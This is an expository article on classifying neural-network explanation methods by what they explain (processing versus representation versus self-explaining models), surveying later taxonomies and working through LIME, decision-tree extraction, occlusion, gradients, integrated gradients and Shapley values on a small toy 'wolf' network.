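# How explanation methods for neural networks are classified by what they explain

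## What there is to explain in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, usually very large, that turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or a next word. Engineers choose the function's general shape, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, over many examples, until its outputs are mostly right. The finished network often works well, but its engineers often cannot say why it gives a particular answer. Researchers who try to explain these answers call their field "explainable AI" or "interpretability".

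Some explanation methods for neural networks account for a single output, such as why the network labelled a photograph "wolf". Others describe what an internal part of the network contains, whether or not that affects the label. The best-known classification of these methods, from *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), is based on this difference and adds a class for models built to explain themselves.

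### Weights, units and activations

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of units would amount to a single weighted sum.

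Units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. He, Zhang and colleagues write two such layers as W₂σ(W₁x) in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of image classifiers. The list of incoming numbers is x, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is ReLU; the formula omits the constants. In image networks, a unit is often a filter channel, a small set of weights that slides over the picture and gives a number at every position.

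After training, a network's weights stay fixed, but its activations change with each input. An activation is the number a unit produces for one input. A layer produces a list of these numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units treated as one quantity, such as 0.6 times unit 12 plus 0.8 times unit 40. Researchers study directions because single units are often hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, and concepts that appear along a direction but not in any single unit. "Component" means any distinct internal part of the network, whether a unit, a layer or a direction.

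The last basic term is the gradient, the rate at which one number in the network changes when another changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to the weights. Some explanation methods instead use the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel to estimate how sensitive the output is to that pixel. Because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, it may not show what would happen if half the picture disappeared.

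### A network small enough to read

Take a network that scores pictures for "wolf". It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: snow in the picture (s), pointed ears (e) and a collar (c). It has three units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, s + e − 1)
- h2 = s
- h3 = c
- y = 2·h1 + h2 + 0·h3

The unit h1 is 1 only when snow and pointed ears are both present. Each of the other two units copies an input. The output y is the "wolf" score.

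| Snow (s) | Pointed ears (e) | Wolf score (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The table has no column for the collar because the weight on h3 is zero, so the collar never changes the score.

The snow example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs where every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The toy network has a milder version of this fault, because it scores a picture with snow and no pointed ears higher than one with pointed ears and no snow.

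In the toy network, explaining a picture's score and explaining what a unit contains are separate tasks. This picture scored 3 because it has both snow and pointed ears, and the network adds extra points when both are present. The unit h3 contains information about whether the animal wears a collar, and it is correct for every possible picture. That fact doesn't help explain the score, and neither explanation can be worked out from the other. Someone who knew exactly what all three units contain, but had not seen the weights in the last line, could not say what any picture would score. The table of scores doesn't show that the network registers collars.

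### The parts of a language model

Language models have the same parts in a more elaborate arrangement, called the transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the list at each position in the text. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

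Each layer holds an attention block and a feed-forward block. With h for the residual stream, and leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write layer ℓ as

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where Attn is the attention block and MLP, for "multi-layer perceptron", is the feed-forward block. Both blocks read the stream and add their output to it. Unroll the two lines and the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that every earlier block has added. This is convenient for explanation, because it allows one to ask what a single block contributed to the total. ResNet has the same additive form: He and colleagues add the input of a few stacked layers back onto their output.

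An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. From the stream at each position, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. It then multiplies the average by learned weights and adds the result to the stream. In the sentence "The wolf stopped because it was tired", a head might give "wolf" most of the weight when computing the average for "it", and so carry information about the wolf to that position.

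The feed-forward block applies the same calculation, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, to each position separately and moves no information between positions. Here b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. The output of σ is a list that is usually much longer than the stream, and its entries are units in the ordinary sense. Attention heads mostly route and combine information, while feed-forward blocks often transform it or supply stored facts, though this is only a tendency. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

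### Why a full listing explains nothing

In one sense there is no mystery about how a neural network produces its output, because anyone who has the parameters can always write down every multiplication and addition that leads from an input to its output, and this trace is never wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), call it the "straightforward explanation" and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

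For the toy network, it is also easy to read because it is only four lines long. ResNet, by contrast, has about 5×10⁷ parameters and uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a single image, according to Gilpin and colleagues. (The operation count depends on the version. He and colleagues give 1.8 billion multiply-adds for their 18-layer network and 11.3 billion for their 152-layer network.) A person reading one operation per second, without sleep, would need more than three hundred years to read the operations for one image.

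Besides being long, the list covers only one photograph. The next photograph would need a new list, and nothing in the first would show what the two have in common. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) criticizes the trace, though accurate, for treating every input independently and compressing nothing. Lillicrap and Kording had made the underlying point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019): the people who build these systems have every weight and can inspect every activation, yet none of them feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

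So an explanation has to leave things out, and Gilpin and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off between interpretability and completeness. An explanation is *interpretable* to the extent that a person can understand it, in terms that are meaningful to that person. It is *complete* to the extent that it describes the system accurately, so that one can anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to judge a method across the whole range of this trade-off, not at a single point. Ribeiro and colleagues use the same trade-off in their method, LIME, which explains a prediction with a simpler model. LIME chooses this model by minimising the sum of its errors in imitating the original near the input in question and a measure of its own complexity.

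How much to simplify an explanation is partly an ethical question. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) defends incomplete explanations on practical grounds, because one that users read correctly may serve them better than a fuller one they misread. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limitations. The two positions are compatible, but satisfying both is difficult because an explanation must be short and still make clear what it omits.

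It is an open question whether every neural network has a description that is both short and accurate. Lillicrap and Kording compare two games. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing Go well. They suspect that image-recognition networks are more like Go, since most of what these networks learn is many particular details about the world. In the work they cite, networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, did not readily compress below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions were unreadable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, but concede that their kind of research would be intractable if this were false.

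Lillicrap and Kording's argument, though, counts against a compact description that could replace the network, and much less against a short, correct answer to one question about it. Such an answer may not need individual parameters and activations. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) argues that these may be at the wrong level of abstraction, and so neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation.

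### Terms for describing an explanation

A *local* explanation covers one input, or one input and its close neighbours. A *global* explanation covers the network's behaviour on all inputs. In the toy network, pointed ears add 2 to the score of a snowy picture and nothing to the score of a picture without snow. "The ears matter" is therefore a good local explanation for a snowy picture but a false one for a picture without snow, and a global explanation has to mention both cases. Ribeiro and colleagues warn more generally that features that are important overall may be unimportant for a particular input, and vice versa.

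*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network actually does. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) is the usual reference for the distinction, complain that researchers constantly conflate the two. Suppose someone explains a score of 3 by saying that the animal has pointed ears and wears no collar. The explanation is plausible because wolves do not wear collars, but it is unfaithful because the collar does not affect the score. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and wrongly takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

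Asking people whether an explanation helped them does not test whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful, because every explanation loses information, and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

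Explanations also differ in what they are supposed to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate *behavioural* faithfulness, where the explanation yields the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory* faithfulness, where its intermediate steps match as well. The rule "3 for snow with ears, 1 for snow alone, otherwise 0" gets every score of the toy network right, but it doesn't describe h1, h2 and h3, and a network with quite different units could produce the same scores. Because nobody can observe a large network's reasoning directly, tests of faithfulness rely on proxies, which can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating these proxies an open problem.

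Explanation methods also differ in when the explaining starts. *Post hoc* methods analyse a network after it has been trained, while the alternative is to design the model so that people can follow it. ISO (2025), the international standards body, separates the two in its technical specification on explainability, calling them post hoc interpretation methods and inherently interpretable components. For language models, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model is interpretable by design if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. Some researchers believe that only models designed for explanation can be explained. Jacovi and Goldberg are sceptical of the label "interpretable by design" and conclude that a model carrying it should have to pass the same tests as any other, because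 many people took attention weights to be interpretable by nature until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

An *intervention* changes or removes an activation and checks what happens to the output, to test for cause rather than correlation. Researchers may delete a component's activation (ablation), overwrite it with its value on a different input (patching), or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). Someone who only watched the toy network would find that h3 follows the collar perfectly, and might conclude that collars affect the score. Overwriting h3 would correct the mistake, because the score would not change. The zero in the toy network's last line also shows that h3 has no effect, but in a network with 50 million parameters, this can rarely be read from a single line.

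## The classification by what is explained

Gilpin and colleagues classify explanation methods by their object, meaning what the explanation is about. The terms "local", "faithful" and "post hoc" don't specify the object. They describe how much an explanation covers, how accurate it is and when it is produced. Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier classified the field by how people evaluate explanations, with or without real users, and Guidotti and colleagues had classified it by the type of problem, such as explaining a whole model or a single outcome. Gilpin and colleagues point out that two methods that seem to address the same problem may answer very different questions.

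### Execution traces and data structures

A *processing explanation* explains why a particular input leads to a particular output. Gilpin and colleagues compare it to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of the steps the program took on one run. A *representation explanation* describes what information the network contains. They compare it to explaining a program's internal data structures, the lists and tables that hold its working information. Suppose a billing program charges a customer too much. The trace might show that the program added tax twice. If the trace looks normal, the data structures might show that the price is stored in the wrong currency.

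Comparing neural networks to computer programs makes networks look easier to understand than they are. A programmer chooses a program's data structures and usually labels them. Nobody does this for a trained network, so a researcher has to find out both what information it holds and where.

A single output can involve billions of operations, and Gilpin and colleagues describe two ways for explanations of processing to handle this. A proxy model is a simpler model that imitates the network, while a salience map highlights the small part of the computation that mattered most. Their processing column lists linear proxy models such as LIME, decision trees, automatic rule extraction and salience mapping. A decision tree reaches an answer through a branching series of questions, and an extracted rule might read "if snow and pointed ears, then wolf". Some rule-extraction methods examine the network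 neuron by neuron, while others use only its inputs and outputs. Both kinds belong in this column because methods are classified by what they explain, not by whether they need access to the network's internals.

The column includes methods that go beyond its question. LIME and salience maps deal with one input at a time, but the decision trees that a method such as DeepRED extracts imitate the network on every input. Later in the paper, Gilpin and colleagues describe these explanations as "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes" and as a way to justify decisions and build trust. That description fits proxy models, which may reach the network's answers by quite different steps, but not a salience map computed from the network's own gradients. It is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to an execution trace.

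### Layers, units and vectors

A network has far fewer internal parts than operations, which makes the parts an attractive thing to explain. ResNet's ten billion or so operations fall into about 100 layers, each of which computes between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel. Gilpin and colleagues divide representation explanations by how much of a layer they consider at once:

- **Layers.** Here all the information in a layer counts together, and the usual test is whether it helps with a problem that the network was not trained for. Razavian and colleagues took the output of an internal layer from a network that classified objects in photographs and gave it to a simple classifier. This was enough to tell species of birds apart and to recognise types of scene, and it beat the best systems of the time.
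- **Units.** Researchers look for pictures that make a single unit respond as strongly as possible, or they measure how well the unit picks out labelled objects, textures and colours. The measuring method is called network dissection.
- **Vectors.** This is Gilpin and colleagues' word for directions. Their example is the concept activation vector, a direction that lines up with a concept people understand, such as stripes.

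The toy wolf network shows why the three can give different results. The unit h1 is 0 when either snow or pointed ears are missing, so a 0 alone does not show which is missing. If h2 is 1, however, there is snow, so a 0 in h1 means the ears are missing. The whole layer therefore contains information about the ears in every snowy picture, although no single unit does. The direction h2 − h1 is 1 when there is snow without pointed ears and 0 in every other case, a pattern that no single unit follows.

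The remaining column is for self-explaining models, which Gilpin and colleagues call explanation-producing systems. They discuss networks with explicit attention, networks trained so that separate dimensions represent separate meaningful factors (disentangled representations), and networks that generate a "because" sentence along with their answer. Their summary table doesn't quite match this discussion. It leaves out generated explanations and lists "scripted conversations", which they don't discuss in the text, and "human evaluation", which is a test rather than a kind of model.

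This column also differs from the other two in a more basic way, because it groups models by how they produce explanations rather than by what they explain. Gilpin and colleagues say that a self-explaining model can make its processing, its representations or some other aspect easier to understand. Later schemes have handled this in several ways, often by moving self-explaining models elsewhere or dropping them.

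### A test for each class

Gilpin and colleagues found four kinds of test for explanations in the literature. Researchers compare an explanation with the original model, check it on a substitute task, see whether it exposes a model with a known bias, or ask people to judge it. Gilpin and colleagues recommend two of these tests for each class.

Explanations of a network's processing can be tested by comparison with the network or on a substitute task. A proxy model makes predictions, so one can count how often it disagrees with the network. Gilpin and colleagues want this done near the input being explained, since a network too complex to imitate everywhere may still be easy to imitate in one region. A salience map makes no predictions, so it must be tested on a substitute task. One option is to cover each part of the picture in turn and record how much the output changes. This is slow, but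 it measures the network's sensitivity directly, and a good map should agree with these measurements.

To evaluate explanations of representations, Gilpin and colleagues recommend testing them on a substitute task, such as detecting a labelled concept, and checking whether they reveal known biases. In the bias test they describe for concept activation vectors, researchers train several versions of a network on pictures with a caption naming the class printed over them. The caption is correct more often in some training sets than in others, so some versions come to depend on the caption and others on the picture. If the method is faithful, the vector for the caption should show high activation in the versions that depend on the caption and low activation in the others. This test is stronger than detecting a concept because it connects the concepts a network contains with those it relies on.

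The recommended tests for self-explaining models are human judgement and, again, the search for biases. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in human judgement. The same system produces both the answer and the explanation, so an unreasonable explanation could mean that the system reasoned badly or that it described good reasoning badly. A system that follows unreasonable rules can also produce a reasonable explanation.

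Gilpin and colleagues say that the representation column of their table has far fewer entries than the others, although it has three and the others have four each. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of evaluation. User studies are not always appropriate, presumably because people have no expectations about what a given unit should contain. Numerical tests, such as adding or removing a representation and measuring the change in performance, were hard to carry out. These tests have since become easier. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat removing, replacing and steering activations as ordinary methods, and they call an analysis mechanistic only if it includes such interventions.

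### Later schemes that sort by object

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) reviews about 400 publications and classifies them twice. Its main taxonomy separates models that are transparent by themselves from models that need post hoc explanation, then divides them by type of model. Its second taxonomy covers only deep learning and extends the one from Gilpin and colleagues. The two taxonomies group some methods differently. The main taxonomy puts methods that trace relevance back to the input in separate branches for image networks and for recurrent networks, which read sequences step by step, while the second classifies them all as salience maps. The main taxonomy also has a single branch for methods that simplify a multi-layer network. The second splits these methods between processing, as decision trees, and representation,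 as vectors.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defend the second taxonomy as an aid to debugging. A developer may need the execution trace or the data structure, depending on why a complex model fails, and the taxonomy helps in choosing the right method. The argument is sensible, but it depends on the developer already having some idea of where the fault lies.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a similar split for image networks. Some methods map the output back onto the input to find the parts that decided it. Others examine how the intermediate layers "see the external world" in general, not necessarily for any specific picture. This split resembles the distinction between local and global explanations. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) treats the two distinctions as nearly the same. It renames Gilpin and colleagues' three classes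 and calls the well-known processing methods local and the representation methods global. The distinctions often coincide, but they are not the same. A decision tree that imitates the whole network is a global explanation of processing, and reading off what a language model's activation contains at one word of one sentence gives a local explanation of a representation.

Holmberg and colleagues also set self-explaining models aside, because they find it hard to imagine automatic explanations that would be valid for people in general across subjects and contexts. They would have human experts give the explanations, using the output of the other methods as evidence. Of the nine papers they reviewed on linking networks to human concepts, seven worked directly on internal representations and two started from explanations of single predictions. The sample is tiny and the search terms favoured work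 on concepts, so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separate an explanation's content from its recipient and purpose, and distinguish four kinds of content. Two of them, learned representations and individual predictions, correspond to representation and processing. A third is the model's overall behaviour. Their example is an image classifier, not a neural network, that recognised horses. Researchers made a heatmap for each picture, showing which pixels had influenced the classification, and a clustering algorithm sorted the heatmaps into four groups. In one group, the classifier had relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of riding. In the remaining two it had relied on a copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. Each heatmap is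 a processing explanation of one picture, but the whole collection is needed to show that the classifier relies on the same few features across many pictures.

The last kind of content that Samek and Müller list is representative examples, which are training examples that help explain how the classifier behaves. Gilpin and colleagues' scheme has no category for explanations based on training data.

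The longest list of objects comes from Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, who merged the terms of more than 50 earlier surveys. They define the object of explanation as the item in the development process that someone wants to explain, and they found five:

- **Processing:** how the model works, including which features matter and where the boundary between two answers lies.
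- **Inner representation:** how the model "sees the world", again divided into units, vectors and layers.
- **Development during training:** how the model changes, and what effect new examples have on it.
- **Uncertainty:** how sure the model is of a prediction.
- **Data:** what the data look like before any model has learned from them.

The processing category is worded more broadly than Gilpin and colleagues' question about one input, and it fits decision trees and extracted rules better. The data category is the furthest from explaining a network. A two-dimensional plot of a data set can be very useful, but it would look the same whichever network someone trained on the data, so it doesn't explain any particular network. Self-explaining models are not on the list. Schwalbe and Finzel put them under a different heading, the interpretability of the model, alongside models that are transparent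 from the start and models that need post hoc explanation. This seems right, because the class of self-explaining models was never defined by what is explained.

### The division in language models

For language models, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) draw this division most clearly in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. They separate *behaviour localisation*, which finds the inputs or components responsible for a prediction, from *information decoding*, which finds what information the activations contain. They consider both necessary to fully understand a prediction. Suppose a model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, in a language where nouns have grammatical gender. Localisation can show which words and attention heads affected the answer, and decoding can show whether and how the model encodes the nouns' gender.

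Localisation now covers components as well as inputs, which is the important change from 2018. This is natural in a transformer because the final stream is a sum and, apart from the rescaling, the step that turns it into scores is linear. The score of a candidate word therefore splits into one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original embedding. A head with a large term contributed directly to the prediction, even if nobody knows what information it carried. So an explanation can refer to internal parts and still be a processing explanation.

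*Toward Transparent AI* (2022) is narrower and covers only methods that look inside a network. It sorts them first by the part they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations (the activations inside the network). It then sorts them by whether they are intrinsic or post hoc, that is, whether they operate during or after training. This comes second on the grounds that how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer than when it does. As the survey notes, this ordering separates some related methods, such as similar training techniques that target weights in one case and neurons in another. Neurons and latent representations have counterparts in Gilpin and colleagues' representation column, but weights and subnetworks do not. A subnetwork that carries out a task processes information as much as it contains it.

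*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) arranges the field "from the outside in". *Behavioural* methods treat the model as a black box and study its inputs and outputs. *Attributional* methods use gradients to trace a prediction to parts of the input. *Concept-based* methods start from high-level concepts and look for them in the activations. *Mechanistic* methods start from the features, neurons, layers and connections and aim to recover the exact computation from input to output. This order mostly reflects how deep into the model a method goes, but the paper also distinguishes mechanistic work by its aim of reverse-engineering models completely and its focus on safety.

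A mechanistic explanation covers both sides of the old division because it is supposed to describe what the components contain and how they combine to produce the output.

Recent surveys of language models mostly keep some form of this arrangement. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) reduce it to two classes, local explainability for particular predictions and mechanistic interpretability for the model's inner workings. They also summarise two older schemes. Zhao and colleagues sort methods first by how people use the model, with attribution and probing under fine-tuned models and written-out reasoning under prompted ones. Singh and colleagues count attribution, plain-language explanations and written-out reasoning as local explanations, so self-explanation is no longer a separate class. They put the analysis of attention heads and other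 internals under global, or mechanistic, explanation.

Barez and colleagues use almost the same four families as Bereska and Gavves: behavioural, input attribution, concept-based and mechanistic. However, the families do not always contain the same methods. Bereska and Gavves cite LIME as a behavioural method because it needs only inputs and outputs. Barez and colleagues classify it as input attribution and reserve "behavioural" for benchmarks and similar tests, which measure what a model does without explaining it.

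Barez and colleagues sort by strength of evidence as well as by object. They count an analysis as mechanistic if it deals with the model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations, does not qualify on its own, but it does once researchers use the direction it found to change the model's behaviour. The object is the same in both cases, but the evidence is stronger in the second. The survey also includes self-explanation, under the name "introspective interpretability", as one of six research orientations, and it has separate chapters on training data and the course of training.

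### How the categories match

The table places each scheme's categories under the three classes from 2018. The last column lists categories that combine processing with representation or cover something else. Several placements are approximate, especially for schemes that sort by depth or evidence.

| Scheme | Processing | Representation | Self-explaining models | Both, or another object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
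| Gilpin and colleagues | Processing | Representation: layers, units, vectors | Explanation-producing systems | None |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, second taxonomy | Processing | Representation | Models designed to simplify their own interpretation | None matched here |
| Samek and Müller | Individual predictions; model behaviour | Learned representations | No class | Representative examples |
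| Schwalbe and Finzel | Processing | Inner representation: units, vectors, layers | Under a separate heading | Development; uncertainty; data |
| Holmberg and colleagues | Feature-based attribution | Internal knowledge representation | Automatically created explanations, set aside | None |
| *Toward Transparent AI* | No separate class | Neurons; latent representations | Partly covered by intrinsic methods | Weights; subnetworks |
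| Ferrando and colleagues | Behaviour localisation: inputs, components | Information decoding | No class | None |
| Bereska and Gavves | Behavioural; attributional | Concept-based | No class | Mechanistic |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Local explainability | No separate class | No separate class | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Barez and colleagues | Input attribution | Concept-based, including probes | Introspective interpretability, as a research orientation | Mechanistic; behavioural; training data; learning dynamics |

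## Explaining how an input leads to an output

A prisoner whom a risk-scoring network rates as dangerous wants to know why this score came out high. Processing explanations address that question directly.

These methods also have practical advantages. Many of them need no access to the network's internals, so someone who can only send inputs and read outputs can use them. Gilpin and colleagues point out that researchers can compare proxy models by how accurate each is at the same level of complexity.

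### Explaining networks as we explain people

Critics complain that these explanations are often incomplete and unfaithful to how the network works. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) accepts this but denies that it is a serious fault when the aim is to judge whether a decision was justified. People explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims. For example, a town council can explain a ban on tall buildings by saying that it wants to protect the local parks and believes the ban will do so. Nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains, which would be little help to anyone who wanted to challenge the ban. Zerilli sees no reason to demand more by default from a network that takes over a job like the council's.

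He requires the explanation to have something like the structure of beliefs and aims, which keeps it short enough to understand. It must also track the system's behaviour well enough for people to predict outputs for new inputs much better than chance. For a network that scores prisoners, the "beliefs" would include the prisoner's age and offence, along with generalisations learned in training, such as "if the offence is serious and the prisoner is over 21, then high risk". If one of these generalisations treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, the prisoner could contest the score without seeing the network's weights.

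The second condition is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can track a system well while leaving out most of what the system uses. Zerilli cites a risk tool that used 137 variables, although Dressel and Farid could predict its output from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions. (The tool may not have been a neural network.) He takes this to show that a short list of beliefs can be enough. But someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the tool relied on race, and if race were correlated with previous convictions, the two-variable account might predict almost as well either way. Zerilli allows that some cases call for deeper explanations. He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, which is reasonable for a risk scorer but would need a separate argument for a language model.

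### Proxy models for one input

LIME, the method from Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single prediction as follows:

1. Divide the input x into pieces that people recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random set of pieces deleted or greyed out.
3. Run the network on each copy z and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
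5. Fit a linear model g with only a few non-zero weights, choosing it to make Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² small. Here z′ is a list of 1s and 0s for the pieces that are present or absent.

The weights of g are the explanation. In one example, an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and the patches with the largest positive weights showed the fretboard.

The toy wolf network gives a score of 3 to a picture with snow, pointed ears and a collar. If all eight combinations of the three features count equally, the best linear fit is g = 2s + e − 0.5, which gives the collar no weight. It is wrong by 0.5 on every picture, including the one it is supposed to explain. If σ shrinks until only the nearest copies matter, the fit approaches g = 3s + 2e − 2. This is exact for the original picture but predicts −2 for a blank one, whose true score is 0. The weight on snow can therefore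 be anything from 2 to 3 depending on the width of the neighbourhood, and nothing in the network determines the right width.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words an explanation should include. LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is a proper test of faithfulness, but on models simple enough to understand without LIME. They also describe cases where LIME must fail. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain the label, and if a network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will match it. They considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

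### Proxy models for the whole network

A decision tree or a list of rules can imitate the network on all inputs. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm runs short of examples as it goes, because every split divides the data again. TREPAN avoids this by using the network as an oracle. As *X-TREPAN* (2015) explains, when too few examples reach a branch, the algorithm makes up more and asks the network to label them. It always extends the branch that most improves fidelity, which *NN2Rules* (2022) defines as

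fidelity = (test cases on which proxy and network agree) / (all test cases)

Two questions are enough to explain the toy network with 100% fidelity. If there is no snow, the score is 0. If there is snow, the score is 3 with pointed ears and 1 without.

Later work improved the sampling. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) reports higher fidelity than standard trees at every tree size tested. A related paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), proves that with enough samples the extracted tree converges to the one that the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. The proof deals with sampling error and does not show that a tree small enough to read can match the network. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) extracts trees from classifiers based on BERT, an early transformer language model, to study gender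 bias. It uses the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning to calculate how many examples and how large a tree are needed to keep the error below a chosen limit with high probability.

Some methods instead use the network's internal workings. DeepRED goes through the network layer by layer to build decision trees. Gilpin and colleagues report that these trees are closely faithful to the network but can be very large and take a lot of time and memory to build.

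High fidelity can also be mistaken for explanatory faithfulness, when it shows only that the proxy behaves like the original model (behavioural faithfulness). According to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), one way to test for explanatory faithfulness is to compare how the proxy and the original rank the input features by importance. The reliability of this test depends on the methods used to measure importance.

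### Attributing a score to the input

Attribution methods give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest is occlusion, which removes a feature and records the drop:

occlusion(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the test for images by moving a grey square over a picture and watching the classifier's output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes of square, from 10 × 10 to 90 × 90 pixels, and settles on 35 × 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. The toy picture scores 3. Removing the snow lowers the score by 3, removing the ears lowers it by 2 and removing the collar changes nothing. These drops add up to 5, more than the score itself. Occlusion counts the 2 points for having both snow and ears twice, because they are lost when either is removed.

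Occlusion needs a run of the network for every region. Input gradients need only one backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ it is approximately so, with

w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

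At each pixel, the map shows the largest absolute value of w across the three colour channels. In the toy network, s + e − 1 is positive near the picture, so y = 2(s + e − 1) + s, and the gradient is 3 for snow, 2 for ears and 0 for the collar. These values equal the occlusion results only because the score here changes linearly as each feature goes from 1 to 0.

Gradients fail when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only reason the output is not 0. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input:

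IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With an all-zero baseline, the toy network's three inputs all equal α along this line. In the first half, h1 is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0, 0). In the second half, the gradient is (3, 2, 0). The averages are 2, 1 and 0. They add up to 3, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. This property is called *completeness*.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. If F is the set of all features and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, then

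φ(i) = Σ |S|!(|F| − |S| − 1)!/|F|! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average of what i adds over all orders in which the features could arrive. If snow arrives before ears, snow adds 1 and ears add 2. If ears arrive first, they add 0 and snow then adds 3. The averages are again 2 for snow and 1 for ears, and the collar gets 0.

| Method, for s = e = c = 1 | Snow | Pointed ears | Collar | Sum |
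|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

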